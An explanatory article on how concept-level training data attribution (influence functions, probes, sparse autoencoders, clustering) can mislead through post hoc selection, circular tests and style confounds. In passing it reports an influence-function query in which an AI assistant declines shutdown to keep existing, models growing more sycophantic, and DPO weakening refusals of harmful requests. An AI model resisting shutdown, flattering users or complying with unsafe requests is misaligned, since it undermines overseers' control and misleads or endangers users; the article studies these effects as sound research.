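# How Concept-Level Explanations of Model Behavior Mislead: Post Hoc Clusters, Wrong Labels and Style Mistaken for Cause

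## How a model's behavior is attributed to concepts in its training data

Training data attribution traces a model's behavior back to the data it learned from. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by having the network repeatedly predict text. Because nobody writes the model's habits in by hand, developers who notice that it flatters users or refuses harmless requests have to work backwards to the texts responsible, and sometimes they find them. For example, *where do llm values come from* describes how Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

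Older attribution methods produce a ranked list of individual training texts, while concept-level attribution explains a model's behavior by a concept found across many texts. The result is a concept explanation, such as "the model flatters its users because its training data contains sycophantic advice."

Concept explanations mostly concern post-training, the stages that turn a network trained on general text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Each example pairs an instruction x with an answer y, and training raises the probability of every token of y (a token is a word or a piece of one), given x and the tokens before it. Training does this by minimizing a loss, which *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) writes in its standard form as the negative sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. Direct preference optimization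 (DPO) usually comes afterwards and uses an accepted and a rejected answer for each prompt. Training raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before the stage. Dolci, the open preference dataset behind the OLMo models, has about 260,000 of these pairs, according to *predictive data debugging* by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Hardly anyone will read that many pairs, so people need some kind of summary.

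### Influence functions

The direct way to learn what one training text did would be to delete it, train the model again and compare. That takes a full training run per text, which is hopeless for a language model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics to neural networks. An influence function estimates how a behavior would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight:

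$$I_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Here z is the training text, and θ is all the parameters at the end of training. The behavior is measured by f, which can be any number that depends smoothly on the parameters, such as the log-probability of one particular flattering reply. The gradient, ∇, is a list with one entry per parameter, showing how fast a quantity rises as that parameter rises. L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The Hessian, H, is a square table of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole training set. It describes how steeply that loss curves as the parameters move in each direction, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised ⊤ marks a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

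The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Training moves parameters to lower the loss, so z pushes them along −∇L. H⁻¹ shrinks that push in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving far in those directions would raise the loss on the other training texts (Koh and Liang call this "resistance"). The dot product with ∇f measures how much the remaining movement strengthens the behavior. A positive score means that more weight on z would strengthen it.

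In a toy model with two parameters, ∇f = (1, 1) and the loss has curvature 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Text P pushes the parameters by (4, 0) and text Q by (0, 2). After division by the curvature (H), the pushes become (0.4, 0) and (0, 2), and their dot products with ∇f give P a score of 0.4 and Q a score of 2. Without H, the scores would be 4 and 2, and P would rank above Q.

The sign of a published score depends on convention. If f is the loss on a query, a helpful text lowers f and gets a negative score under the formula above. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus sign so that helpful texts get positive scores.

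A bigger problem is that an influence score may not predict what would happen if a text were deleted and the model retrained from scratch. The mathematics assumes that the model is at a unique minimum of its loss, which is not true of large networks, and H cannot be inverted exactly for billions of parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian known as EK-FAC. They acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. They argue that the score instead approximates how the trained model would respond to extra weight on z while a penalty keeps its outputs and parameters close to their original values.

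### Why researchers moved from single texts to concepts

Rankings of individual training texts often consist of texts that resemble the query only in wording. Grosse and colleagues used a query in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down because it "would prefer to continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, all of the top 20 training texts shared short runs of words with the query and had little else to do with it. One concerned Anglican churches in colonial America, which had "grown accustomed to existing under their own authority". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, followed by one about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Both share a theme with the query but almost no wording. The problem seems to be smaller in larger models, at least for queries like this one.

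*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) separated content from form by rendering each of five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice among four letters, or JSON. It then compared the loss gradients of the 35 resulting datasets on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Different benchmarks in the same kind of format scored about 0.4, while the same benchmark in different kinds of format scored about 0.0. The pattern held in eight models from four families. The measurement uses plain gradient similarity, with no Hessian, so it applies most directly to attribution tools that need less computation, such as LESS, which selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity. When its target was the multiple-choice test MMLU, LESS selected examples with single-letter answers at 3.7 times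 their share of the pool.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a proper Hessian approximation improves attribution in small models of the GPT-2 type. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the corpus minus every sentence with some property, kept the cases that only the full model got right, and checked whether influence scores pointed to the missing sentences. Their curvature-corrected methods beat plain gradient similarity, and for one grammatical construction, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. The results were worse for facts. With a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of the top ten sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned both entities, while 66 percent mentioned just one. Some of the mismatch seemed to be an artifact, since 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb,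 such as a city name followed by a date, which the researchers attributed to how they normalized the scores. A sentence that mentions only Paris may well help a model learn about Paris, so not all of these results are errors. But someone who used such a list to find where the model learned the fact would usually be looking at the wrong kind of text.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this problem to the query. Sycophancy can take many forms, and any single sycophantic reply also has a topic, length and vocabulary unrelated to sycophancy. An influence function that targets that reply can't separate the sycophancy from these other features.

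Some behaviors have no small set of responsible examples, which is another reason to look past single texts. Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over many sequences rather than concentrated in a handful. Rosser and Lee report a similar result in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on a sample of about 25,000 SFT examples and ranked every example by how much it seemed to contribute to each of seven behaviors, using influence functions, probes, activation comparisons and a language-model judge. Then they removed the top 10 or 25 percent and trained again. For most behaviors this did no better than removing examples at random, with refusal the clear exception. The model still told users that their feelings were valid after the top 10 percent was removed, although only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained that kind of phrase. Several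 of the behaviors appeared even after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already picked up an assistant persona in an earlier stage and that almost any chat-like data brings it out. Their setup was a scaled-down version of SFT, so the full-size process might behave differently. The finding also doesn't clearly favor concept explanations, because they still attribute a behavior to a subset of the data, only a larger one, and no subset explains a behavior that comes from all of the data.

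### How a concept becomes something to compute with

Before any formula can use "sycophantic advice", the phrase needs a counterpart in numbers. One place to find it is inside the model. While a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, the activations, and researchers look for directions in that space that go with a trait. A probe is a simple classifier that finds such a direction. Rosser and Lee had a language model write answers that would score very high or very low on a behavior, recorded the activations, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart. They then scored any document x as

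$$s(x) = \hat{w}^{\top}\,(h(x)-\mu)$$

where h(x) is the document's average activation, μ is the average over all the training documents, and ŵ is the classifier's direction, scaled to length one. A document scores high if it lies further along the direction than the typical document does.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a concept chosen beforehand. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a list of features, few of them active at once, and rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum of the features' directions. The list is usually long, but *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a small SAE with 32 features, about five of them active per input. GPT-5 named each feature based on the 15 responses that activated it most. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that SAE features are often meaningful but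 that their efficacy is still disputed. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that a probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it, and that a feature can help rebuild the activations without playing a role in the model's computation. They instead train a model from the start with a layer of human-readable concepts, but this does not help explain a model that was trained without one.

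SAE features can also be used to group training data. Kowal and colleagues put a text in a feature's group whenever the feature's activation exceeds 0.1, so one text can belong to many groups. Their SAE came from one of Google's Gemma models, but they were explaining the behavior of Qwen2.5-7B. The groups therefore reflect how the Gemma model represents the text rather than how Qwen does. They chose SAEs for efficiency and simplicity and do not claim that this is the best way to cluster.

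The other common method starts from embeddings and does not use the model under study. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, built so that similar texts lie close together, and a cluster is a group that an algorithm forms from texts with similar numbers. The best-known algorithm, k-means, starts by placing k centers among the texts, where the user chooses k. It assigns each text to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its texts, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every text then belongs to exactly one of k clusters, whether or not the data has k natural groups.

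One mixed form, from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, turns each DPO pair into a single vector, the average activation of the accepted answer minus that of the rejected one. It also turns each test prompt into a vector, the activation of the answer after DPO minus that of the answer before. Comparing every prompt with every pair gives a grid of similarities. Ward's method then sorts the grid's rows and columns into blocks by repeatedly merging the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. In OLMo 2, one block corresponded to formatting changes, another to wordier greetings, and two to compliance with harmful requests.

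### Concept Influence and its shortcuts

Concept Influence keeps the influence function but changes its target, f, from the log-probability of a particular reply to the activation of a concept. This activation is the dot product of a direction v, taken from a probe or an SAE, with the model's activations a at some layer.

$$I_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big[v^{\top}a(x_{\text{test}};\theta)\big]^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

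Kowal and colleagues leave the minus sign out of their printed version. With it restored, a positive score means that more weight on z would raise the concept's activity on the test input. The method still needs test inputs, for which they use the fine-tuned model's replies that a judge model scored highest for the trait, averaging the gradients over several of them. But a training text no longer scores higher for making those exact words more likely. In their retraining experiments, this mostly worked better than ordinary influence functions, but it was no faster, taking 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples against 1,161, not counting the time to approximate H⁻¹.

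The speed comes from approximations, and Kowal and colleagues derive two popular fast methods by making these approximations one after another. They first set H to the identity matrix, which effectively removes it. The calculation then leaves out the resistance of the rest of the training set, which reversed the order of P and Q in the toy model.

Next they split each gradient with the chain rule. A change in parameters affects the output by way of the activations, so each gradient is a product of a Jacobian J, a table of how every activation responds to every parameter, and a gradient with respect to the activations themselves. The score becomes

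$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v^{\top} M\,\nabla_a L(z), \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^{\top}$$

The matrix M describes how an update made on the training text carries over to the activations on the test input. Setting M to the identity as well leaves −v⊤∇ₐL(z), which does not depend on the test input. This shortcut assumes that what the model learns from one text transfers to another, and to the same degree for every text. That is a strong assumption when the training data is faulty arithmetic and the behavior is malice in conversation. Kowal and colleagues found the methods that use less compute to be less reliable in such cases.

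What remains is the push that z exerts on the activations, projected onto the concept. To avoid computing gradients at all, they replace the push with a difference between two activations, one for the training answer y and one for the answer y′ that the model itself would give to the same prompt x:

$$I_{\text{pd}}(z) = v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

This is projection difference, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 in their work on "persona vectors", directions that represent character traits. The rationale is that training moves the model from the answer it would have given toward the answer in the data. That is plausible, but projection difference is a substitute for the gradient, not derived from it. The formula no longer includes the loss, and the difference isn't guaranteed to point the same way as the gradient. The vector filter also drops the model's own answer, leaving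 v⊤a(x, y), so it scores how strongly a text displays the concept, regardless of whether the model would have written much the same thing anyway. On the same 1,000 examples, projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

A small example with two-dimensional activations shows what is at stake. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) stand for flattery.

| Training example | Activation of the training answer | Activation of the model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference | Cosine |
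|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | (4, 2.5) | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, −1) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| C | (2, −1) | (0, 2) | 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.33 |

The vector filter gives example A a score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 and ranks it first. But the model's own answer already scores 4.4, so training on A would teach it little about flattery. Example B contains less flattery than A but moves the model much further, from −0.2 to 3.0, so projection difference ranks it first. Example C gets a slightly positive score from the vector filter, although training on it would make the model flatter less.

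The last column applies when the score is a cosine, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Goodfire ranks DPO pairs this way, using the rejected answer in place of the model's own. Cosine compares only direction, so A and B tie, even though B's difference is eight times as long. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels instead use dot products on DPO data without dividing by length. Before any training, they used the dataset alone to predict how the values of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct would change. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Scores that take little compute can therefore help predict the effects of training, at least in aggregate.

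Errors in v also affect these methods. When Kowal and colleagues correlated the scores of four methods across their datasets, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter tended to agree with one another more than the two methods that need less compute agreed with ordinary influence functions. The choice of v seems to affect the ranking more than the treatment of gradients does. A more exact Hessian will not correct v if it represents something other than the concept it is named after.

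### Four claims in one sentence

"The model flatters its users because its training data contains sycophantic advice" sounds like a single claim. It contains at least four:

1. The analyst did not pick this group of texts merely because it fits the behavior.
2. Sycophancy is what holds the group together, and not some other property its members share.
3. The label "sycophantic advice" describes the texts in the group.
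4. Changing those texts and training again would change how much the model flatters.

A concept-level explanation can be wrong about whether a cluster of training texts caused the behavior, why those texts were grouped together, or how to label them, and it can be wrong about one of these while right about the others. An analyst with a thousand clusters and one known behavior will probably find a cluster that resembles the behavior, whether or not it caused it, and that cluster may be coherent and well labeled. In a cluster of letters to people in trouble, nearly every letter might contain flattery, so a "flattery" label would fit even if the texts were grouped by their letter format. A cluster that was grouped by sycophancy might be labeled "relationship advice" because the few texts that the labeling model saw happened to be about relationships.

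The claim that a concept in the training data causes a behavior can be wrong even when the concept has been identified and labeled correctly. One behavior Rosser and Lee studied was the use of bold type, which the training data marks with pairs of asterisks. A plain text search finds every instance, so there is no need for clusters or labels that might be wrong. They removed the asterisks from all the training examples and trained again, and the share of answers with bold type did not go down.

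## Choosing clusters and features after seeing the behavior

Developers usually search for the concept behind a behavior after they have seen the behavior. For example, a developer notices that a model flatters its users, looks through several hundred clusters of training texts or several thousand SAE features, and chooses one that seems to fit. This is called post hoc selection, which means choosing the cluster, feature or test after seeing the behavior or data that it should explain.

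Developers can legitimately look through the data for patterns before forming a hypothesis about what a model has learned, and many good hypotheses start this way. But the data that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it. If the data had come out differently, the developer would have picked a different cluster, and that one would have seemed to fit too. To confirm the hypothesis, the developer needs data that played no part in the choice, or at least a calculation that accounts for the search for a cluster that fit.

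Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named the practice of hiding this step. HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as though it had come before them. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, reviews and disputes twelve costs that Kerr attributed to the practice. For a concept explanation, when someone thought of it probably matters less than how many other concepts would have explained the behavior equally well, which a reader can't judge if the report mentions only the chosen concept.

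### The best of 16,384 features

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features that are independent of one another and unrelated to which answer was accepted. An analyst measures how much more active each feature is on accepted answers than on rejected ones. The analyst then computes a z-score for each feature by dividing the average difference by its standard error, which is how far such an average typically falls from zero by chance.

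A feature with no real effect has a 5 percent chance of a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, the conventional cutoff for statistical significance. Out of 16,384 such features, about 819 will pass. If one label in a hundred sounds related to flattery, about eight of the 819 will have such a label, and each would make a plausible explanation of why the model flatters.

Picking only the most extreme feature doesn't help, because the largest of 16,384 z-scores will be somewhere near 4 by chance alone. A z-score that extreme would be very strong evidence if the analyst had tested only one feature, since it occurs by chance about once in 16,000 tests, but here the analyst has tested about that many features.

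The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect) of 0.000003 or less, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.7. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5 percent. It works even when features overlap, as SAE features do, although the cutoff is then stricter than necessary and the analyst will miss more real effects. Counting the tests is harder, because someone who browses a map of features until one looks right has made hundreds of comparisons by eye and doesn't know how many to divide by.

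### Two clusters from one bell curve

Correcting for the number of tests is no use when the test itself is circular. Take 200 random draws from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is only one population, so there are no groups to discover. K-means with two clusters will cut the draws near the middle, with about 100 on each side. The two halves will have averages of about −0.8 and 0.8, and the standard deviation within each half will be about 0.6. An ordinary t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

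$$t \approx \frac{0.8-(-0.8)}{0.6\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}}} \approx 19$$

The p-value is below 10⁻⁴⁰, small enough to stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for any SAE that could be built. More data makes the problem worse, and with 2,000 draws, t rises to nearly 60. The t-test assumes that the draws were grouped without using the measurements. But k-means put the low numbers in one group and the high numbers in the other, so the averages had to differ.

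*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) describes the same mistake in biology. Researchers cluster cells by gene activity to find candidate cell types, then use the same data to test for differences between those types. A function in the widely used software package Seurat has this problem.

Finding the clusters in 100 of the draws and running the test on the other 100 doesn't fix the problem either. Before testing, the analyst has to assign each new draw to a cluster, and can only do so by its value. The low draws again go into one group and the high draws into the other. With about 50 draws in each group, t is still around 13. Gao and colleagues simulated a version of this 2,000 times with data that had no real clusters, and the ordinary test still produced far too many false positives.

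The analyst could validly compare the clusters on something that had no role in forming them. If each draw came with an unrelated coin flip, for example, the analyst could compare the share of heads in the two clusters, even without splitting the sample. Kriegeskorte and colleagues included this qualification in 2009 when they warned neuroscientists about circular analysis, or double dipping, which they defined as "the use of the same data for selection and selective analysis". They held that double dipping invalidates a test unless the test statistic is independent of the selection criterion when there is no real effect. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, which quotes their definition, argues that the popular version of the rule, that researchers may use data only once, is too general.

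Splitting data by an earlier measurement can make an analysis circular, even without a clustering algorithm. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes neurons whose overall activity did not change after a manipulation. The researchers then split them by their activity beforehand, and the initially quiet neurons appeared to have become more active. Some of them were probably quiet only by chance at the first measurement and then returned to normal. The same thing would happen if a developer grouped prompts by how much a model flattered the user before DPO. Sampled answers vary, so the prompts with the least flattering answers would tend to get more flattering ones the next time, even without training.

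### How selective inference allows for the clustering

Gao and colleagues repair the test by taking the clustering into account. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a gap this large in data with no real difference. Their selective p-value is the probability of a gap this large given that the algorithm has found these two clusters:

$$p = \mathbb{P}\big(\lVert \bar X_1-\bar X_2\rVert \ge \lVert \bar x_1-\bar x_2\rVert \;\big|\; C_1, C_2 \in \mathcal{C}(X)\big)$$

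Here x is the observed data, C₁ and C₂ are the two clusters, and X is a random dataset with no real difference between them. The bars mark each cluster's average, and 𝒞(X) is the set of clusters the algorithm finds in X.

Nobody can calculate this probability directly, because it depends on unknown properties of the population. So Gao and colleagues hold everything about the data fixed except the distance between the two averages. They move the clusters closer together or farther apart and work out at which distances the algorithm would still find the same two clusters. In one of their examples, the averages were 4 apart, and the algorithm found the same clusters at any distance from 2.8 up. A fair test therefore compares 4 only with chance distances above 2.8, because the algorithm would not have found these clusters at smaller distances.

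In a made-up example with the same two distances, each cluster has only two points, each point has two measurements, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. By chance, the distance exceeds 4 with probability 0.00034, which is the ordinary p-value, and exceeds 2.8 with probability 0.0198. The selective p-value is 0.00034 divided by 0.0198, or about 0.017, which is about 50 times the ordinary p-value.

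*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the approach to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) tests one measurement at a time, which is closer to what someone would do with SAE features. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) compares several clusters at once.

These tests are hard to apply to training data. The method of Gao and colleagues assumes normally distributed noise and independent observations, but training texts often share a source or template. The method is also somewhat less able to detect real differences because it holds so much of the data fixed. Even a valid result would show only that two clusters differ by more than clustering alone would produce, and that difference might have nothing to do with the behavior.

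### Keeping the preference labels out of the clusters

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) avoid the circular test in another way, by clustering on one quantity and testing a different one. They also reverse the usual order by first searching the Dolci preference data for concepts a model might learn and then comparing the results with a trained model.

Bhalla and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on Dolci's SFT examples, then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the model's activations. SAEs often split one concept into several narrow features, so they grouped features that tend to fire on the same texts. They linked the 1 percent of feature pairs with the strongest tendency to fire together, then ran an algorithm that finds tightly linked communities in the resulting network, which gave 814 clusters. They grouped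 the features using the SAE's training texts, so the preference labels, which mark the accepted answer in each DPO pair, could not affect the clusters.

Next they grouped the DPO pairs. For each pair and each feature cluster, they added how often its features fire on the accepted answer to how often they fire on the rejected one. Swapping the two answers doesn't change this sum, so two pairs about graphic content can end up together even if the refusal is the accepted answer in one and the rejected answer in the other. They set aside the 5 percent of pairs with the least activity and sorted the other 246,849 into 512 data clusters with a version of k-means.

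Only then did the labels come in. A feature scores +1 if it fires on more than 1 percent of the tokens in the accepted answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The average over a feature cluster is the pair's signed score u. In a cluster of ten features, if four fire only on the accepted answer and one only on the rejected answer, u is 0.3. For every combination of a data cluster and a feature cluster, they then compared the average of u inside the data cluster with the average outside it, using Welch's statistic, a form of the t-test that allows the two groups to have different spreads:

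$$\Delta = \bar u_{\text{in}}-\bar u_{\text{out}}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

Here s² is the variance of u in each group and n is the number of pairs. A positive Δ means accepted answers favor the concept more in this part of the data than elsewhere.

This design solves the problem from the bell-curve example. If the preference labels were coin flips, the data clusters would be the same, but the signed scores would change sign at random and average zero within any cluster, apart from noise. An analyst can therefore fairly compare the labels between clusters, as with the unrelated coin flip.

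Bhalla and colleagues note that accepted answers may be longer in general, which could push more features over the threshold on the accepted side. Comparing a cluster with the rest of the data by subtracting the outside average also removes this bias if it is the same everywhere. If accepted answers are much longer in one cluster and only slightly longer in the rest, some of the bias remains and can look like a preference for a concept.

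The design does less to address the number of comparisons. Combining 814 feature clusters with 512 data clusters gives 416,768 tests. If no effect were real, nearly 21,000 of them would pass at the 5 percent level, and a Bonferroni cutoff would be a z of about 5.3. Bhalla and colleagues don't apply a significance cutoff by default. They drop feature clusters with fewer than ten features and data clusters with fewer than 25 pairs, run a consistency check, and rank what is left by effect size. The second filter removes nothing, because their smallest data cluster has 28 pairs. They don't rank by z because a very large cluster can have a high z even when the effect is tiny. Ranking by effect size is reasonable, but it favors small clusters, where averages are noisier. In a data cluster of 28 pairs, chance moves the average almost four times as far as in one of 401, the median size.

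The consistency check splits the data into even-numbered and odd-numbered rows and keeps a result only if Δ has the same sign in both halves. An effect that isn't real will pass half the time by chance. The check is even weaker for effects that look large, because the overall effect is roughly the average of the effects in the two halves, and when chance makes that average large, both halves usually have the same sign. About 97.5 percent of the null effects that pass a 5 percent test on the full data would also pass the sign check. Bhalla and colleagues rank results by the smaller of the two half-effects, which is somewhat stricter but still uses both halves to select results.

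They could make better use of the same split by choosing the top results in one half and testing them in the other. This would work here, unlike in the bell-curve example, because assigning a pair to a data cluster doesn't involve its label. If the top 100 results from the first half were all flukes, about 50 would keep their sign in the second, and only two or three would pass a 5 percent test in the same direction. This test would still be too lenient if one half contained near-copies of pairs in the other. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that pairs can share topics, templates or sources, which inflates the Welch statistics. Alternating rows would tend to put related pairs in both halves, so splitting by source would be a stricter test.

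Researchers could also randomly reassign the accepted and rejected labels within each pair and rerun the ranking, repeating this many times. This would take fairly little compute because the clusters would not change, and it would show how large the top effects get when the labels carry no information.

A second version of the pipeline starts from prompts. It groups features that fire on similar prompts, selects the DPO pairs where each group is most active, and looks for concepts that are stronger in those pairs' accepted answers than in their rejected ones. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless ones. The pipeline clusters answer features by how their accepted-minus-rejected differences vary together, so the accepted/rejected labels affect the clusters. The circularity is limited because the prompts alone determine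 which pairs are compared.

### Predicting the trained model

The better evidence comes from what happened after training. Bhalla and colleagues sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO, measured how much each feature cluster had changed, and compared the changes with their predictions from the data. R², the share of the variation in the actual changes that the predictions account for, was 0.9 for the version that starts from answer features and 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. They think the second figure is lower because many prompt clusters make up only about 0.1 percent of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

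A prediction like this is much stronger evidence than a sign check. A fluke in the preference labels might produce a large Δ, but it wouldn't make the trained model change in the same way unless the model had learned from it. With 814 unrelated pairs of numbers, R² would typically be about 0.001. Sun and colleagues' predictions about OLMo's values are the same kind of evidence.

Still, a high R² supports the method as a whole more than any particular explanation. A few clusters with very large changes, such as in formatting, can produce a high R² even if many of the smaller predictions are wrong. The test prompts also came from Dolci, and DPO should make features that are common in the accepted answers more common in the model's answers to those same prompts. Part of the 0.9 may simply reflect this expected effect.

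*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) discusses a related form of circular reasoning, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that it affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade, and recommends testing a proposed discovery against a benchmark model that includes what is already known. Here the benchmark could be a prediction based only on the length and formatting of the accepted answers. If it did nearly as well as the 814 concepts, the concepts would add little.

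Bhalla and colleagues also checked some predictions outside Dolci. Their pipeline found many pairs in which the accepted answer complies with an unsafe request, which suggested that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards. On standard safety tests, the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO, and so did three other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to the appendix, the largest of these was trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. The behavior therefore looks more robust, but its connection to Dolci is less clear. Both datasets may contain similar pairs, or DPO on this sort of data may tend to weaken refusals for some other reason.

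The prompt-based version led to four narrower predictions: more flattery in answers about physics, more questionable fan fiction, more invented links to sensitive resources, and better recognition of which benchmark a question came from. All four increased after DPO. But Bhalla and colleagues present these as some of the most interesting and egregious cases, and don't say how many less striking predictions they checked in the same way. Four successes out of four attempts would be much stronger evidence than four out of forty. Even when a prediction is correct, finding out whether the behavior would go away without those pairs takes another training run.

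### Fixing the concepts in advance

Concepts don't have to come from a search. A developer can write down a concept such as "sycophantic advice" before looking at the data, build a probe for it, and test only that concept. If they run no other tests, the 5 percent cutoff needs no correction.

Madsen and colleagues do this on a much larger scale. They trained their model, Steerling-8B, with a library of 33,732 labeled concepts that they drew up before the model existed. They argue for a fixed library partly because explanations found afterward could easily have been different. SAEs trained from different random starting points produce different features, and two models that perform equally well can work differently inside. With a shared library, each new model at least gets an explanation in the same terms.

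Building the library still required many choices. A language model tagged 44 million passages, which gave about 14 million distinct tags, and k-means grouped the tags into candidate concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried nine settings for the number of clusters, from 100 to 100,000, and chose 80,000, although their coherence scores had begun to level off at around 40,000. They discarded about 17,000 clusters that fell below their coherence cutoffs and merged near-duplicates in several rounds, each with a looser similarity threshold. Other reasonable choices would have produced a different library. But no one could have adjusted these choices to fit the behavior of a model that hadn't been trained yet, which rules out one kind of post hoc selection.

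People can still choose among Steerling-8B's 33,732 labeled concepts after seeing the behavior. The score of each output token can be broken down exactly into contributions from the model's concepts, but some concept will always rank first. Only about 80 of the labels describe tone and eight relate to alignment, so a behavior such as flattery may have no close match. For whatever the labeled concepts miss, the model has a much larger set of "unknown" concepts that it learns without labels, plus a remainder that belongs to no concept. Unknown concepts, like SAE features, can be named only after training. The link to training data is even weaker, because Madsen and colleagues retrieve passages that resemble the output and state that this shows similarity, not causation. The breakdown can therefore show that a concept contributed to an answer without showing that training texts about the concept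 are the reason.

Even if researchers write down a concept in advance, they still have to choose the layer to read activations from, the threshold at which a feature counts as active, and the number of clusters. Four layers, three thresholds and five cluster counts make 60 possible analyses. If these were independent and there were no real effect, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5 percent significance level would be about 95 percent. In practice the analyses overlap heavily, so the chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5 percent.

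This is a problem even if the analyst doesn't run all 60. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a single analysis can suffer from multiple comparisons if its details depend on the data. Suppose an analyst looks at the activations, decides that layer 20 gives the cleanest separation, and runs one test there. With different data, layer 24 might have looked cleaner, and the analyst would have run the test there instead. An honest analyst can still have had many chances to find something, especially if the choice that feels natural also gives the expected answer. Gelman's *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) notes that these choices include how researchers prepare the data as well as how they analyze it. In concept attribution, preparation includes deciding which texts to discard as too short or too quiet and how to average activations over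 an answer.

Small inconsistencies in a paper can make such choices hard to reconstruct. The main text of *Anatomy of Post-Training* describes an SAE for layer 24, trained on chat logs and the web dataset FineWeb, but the appendix describes one for layer 20, trained on chat logs and the Pile, another text dataset. This may be a slip, or the researchers may have used more than one SAE, in which case readers would want to know whether the results agreed.

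Researchers also choose which behavior to explain. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO increased flattery in answers about physics. On general sycophancy tests, however, the model already scored high before DPO, and its scores changed only slightly afterward. A developer trying to explain sycophancy in general would have found little change to attribute to the preference data. Bhalla and colleagues identified the narrower behavior from a cluster in the data, then wrote new prompts to measure it in the trained model. That is a sound way to follow up an exploratory finding, but the result supports a claim about physics questions, not the much broader claim that DPO made the model sycophantic.

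## Clusters that follow style or source instead of subject

A developer who fixes the clusters before looking at the model's behavior still doesn't know why the texts in a cluster were grouped together. Their embeddings might be similar because the texts are all about immigration, or because they are all tweets or all in French.

### How source and style get into embeddings

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a political scientist who pools US senators' tweets with summaries of congressional bills and runs k-means on the embeddings, hoping to find topics. Some of the clusters consist mostly of tweets and others mostly of bill summaries.

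Training methods help explain this. Developers train embedding models on pairs of related texts, pulling the two embeddings in a pair together and pushing them away from those of other texts in the same batch. They often draw a batch from a single source, so training rarely compares a tweet with a bill, and the two kinds of text can end up in separate regions. Multilingual models also learn from translated pairs, but training on large amounts of text in one language at a time tends to push the languages apart.

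Embeddings also reflect writing style. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared thirteen embedding models on French literary texts and found that the passages by each of three authors, Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, formed a tight group even though their topics varied. A shared topic therefore can't explain why each group was tight, though topic as well as style could explain the differences between groups.

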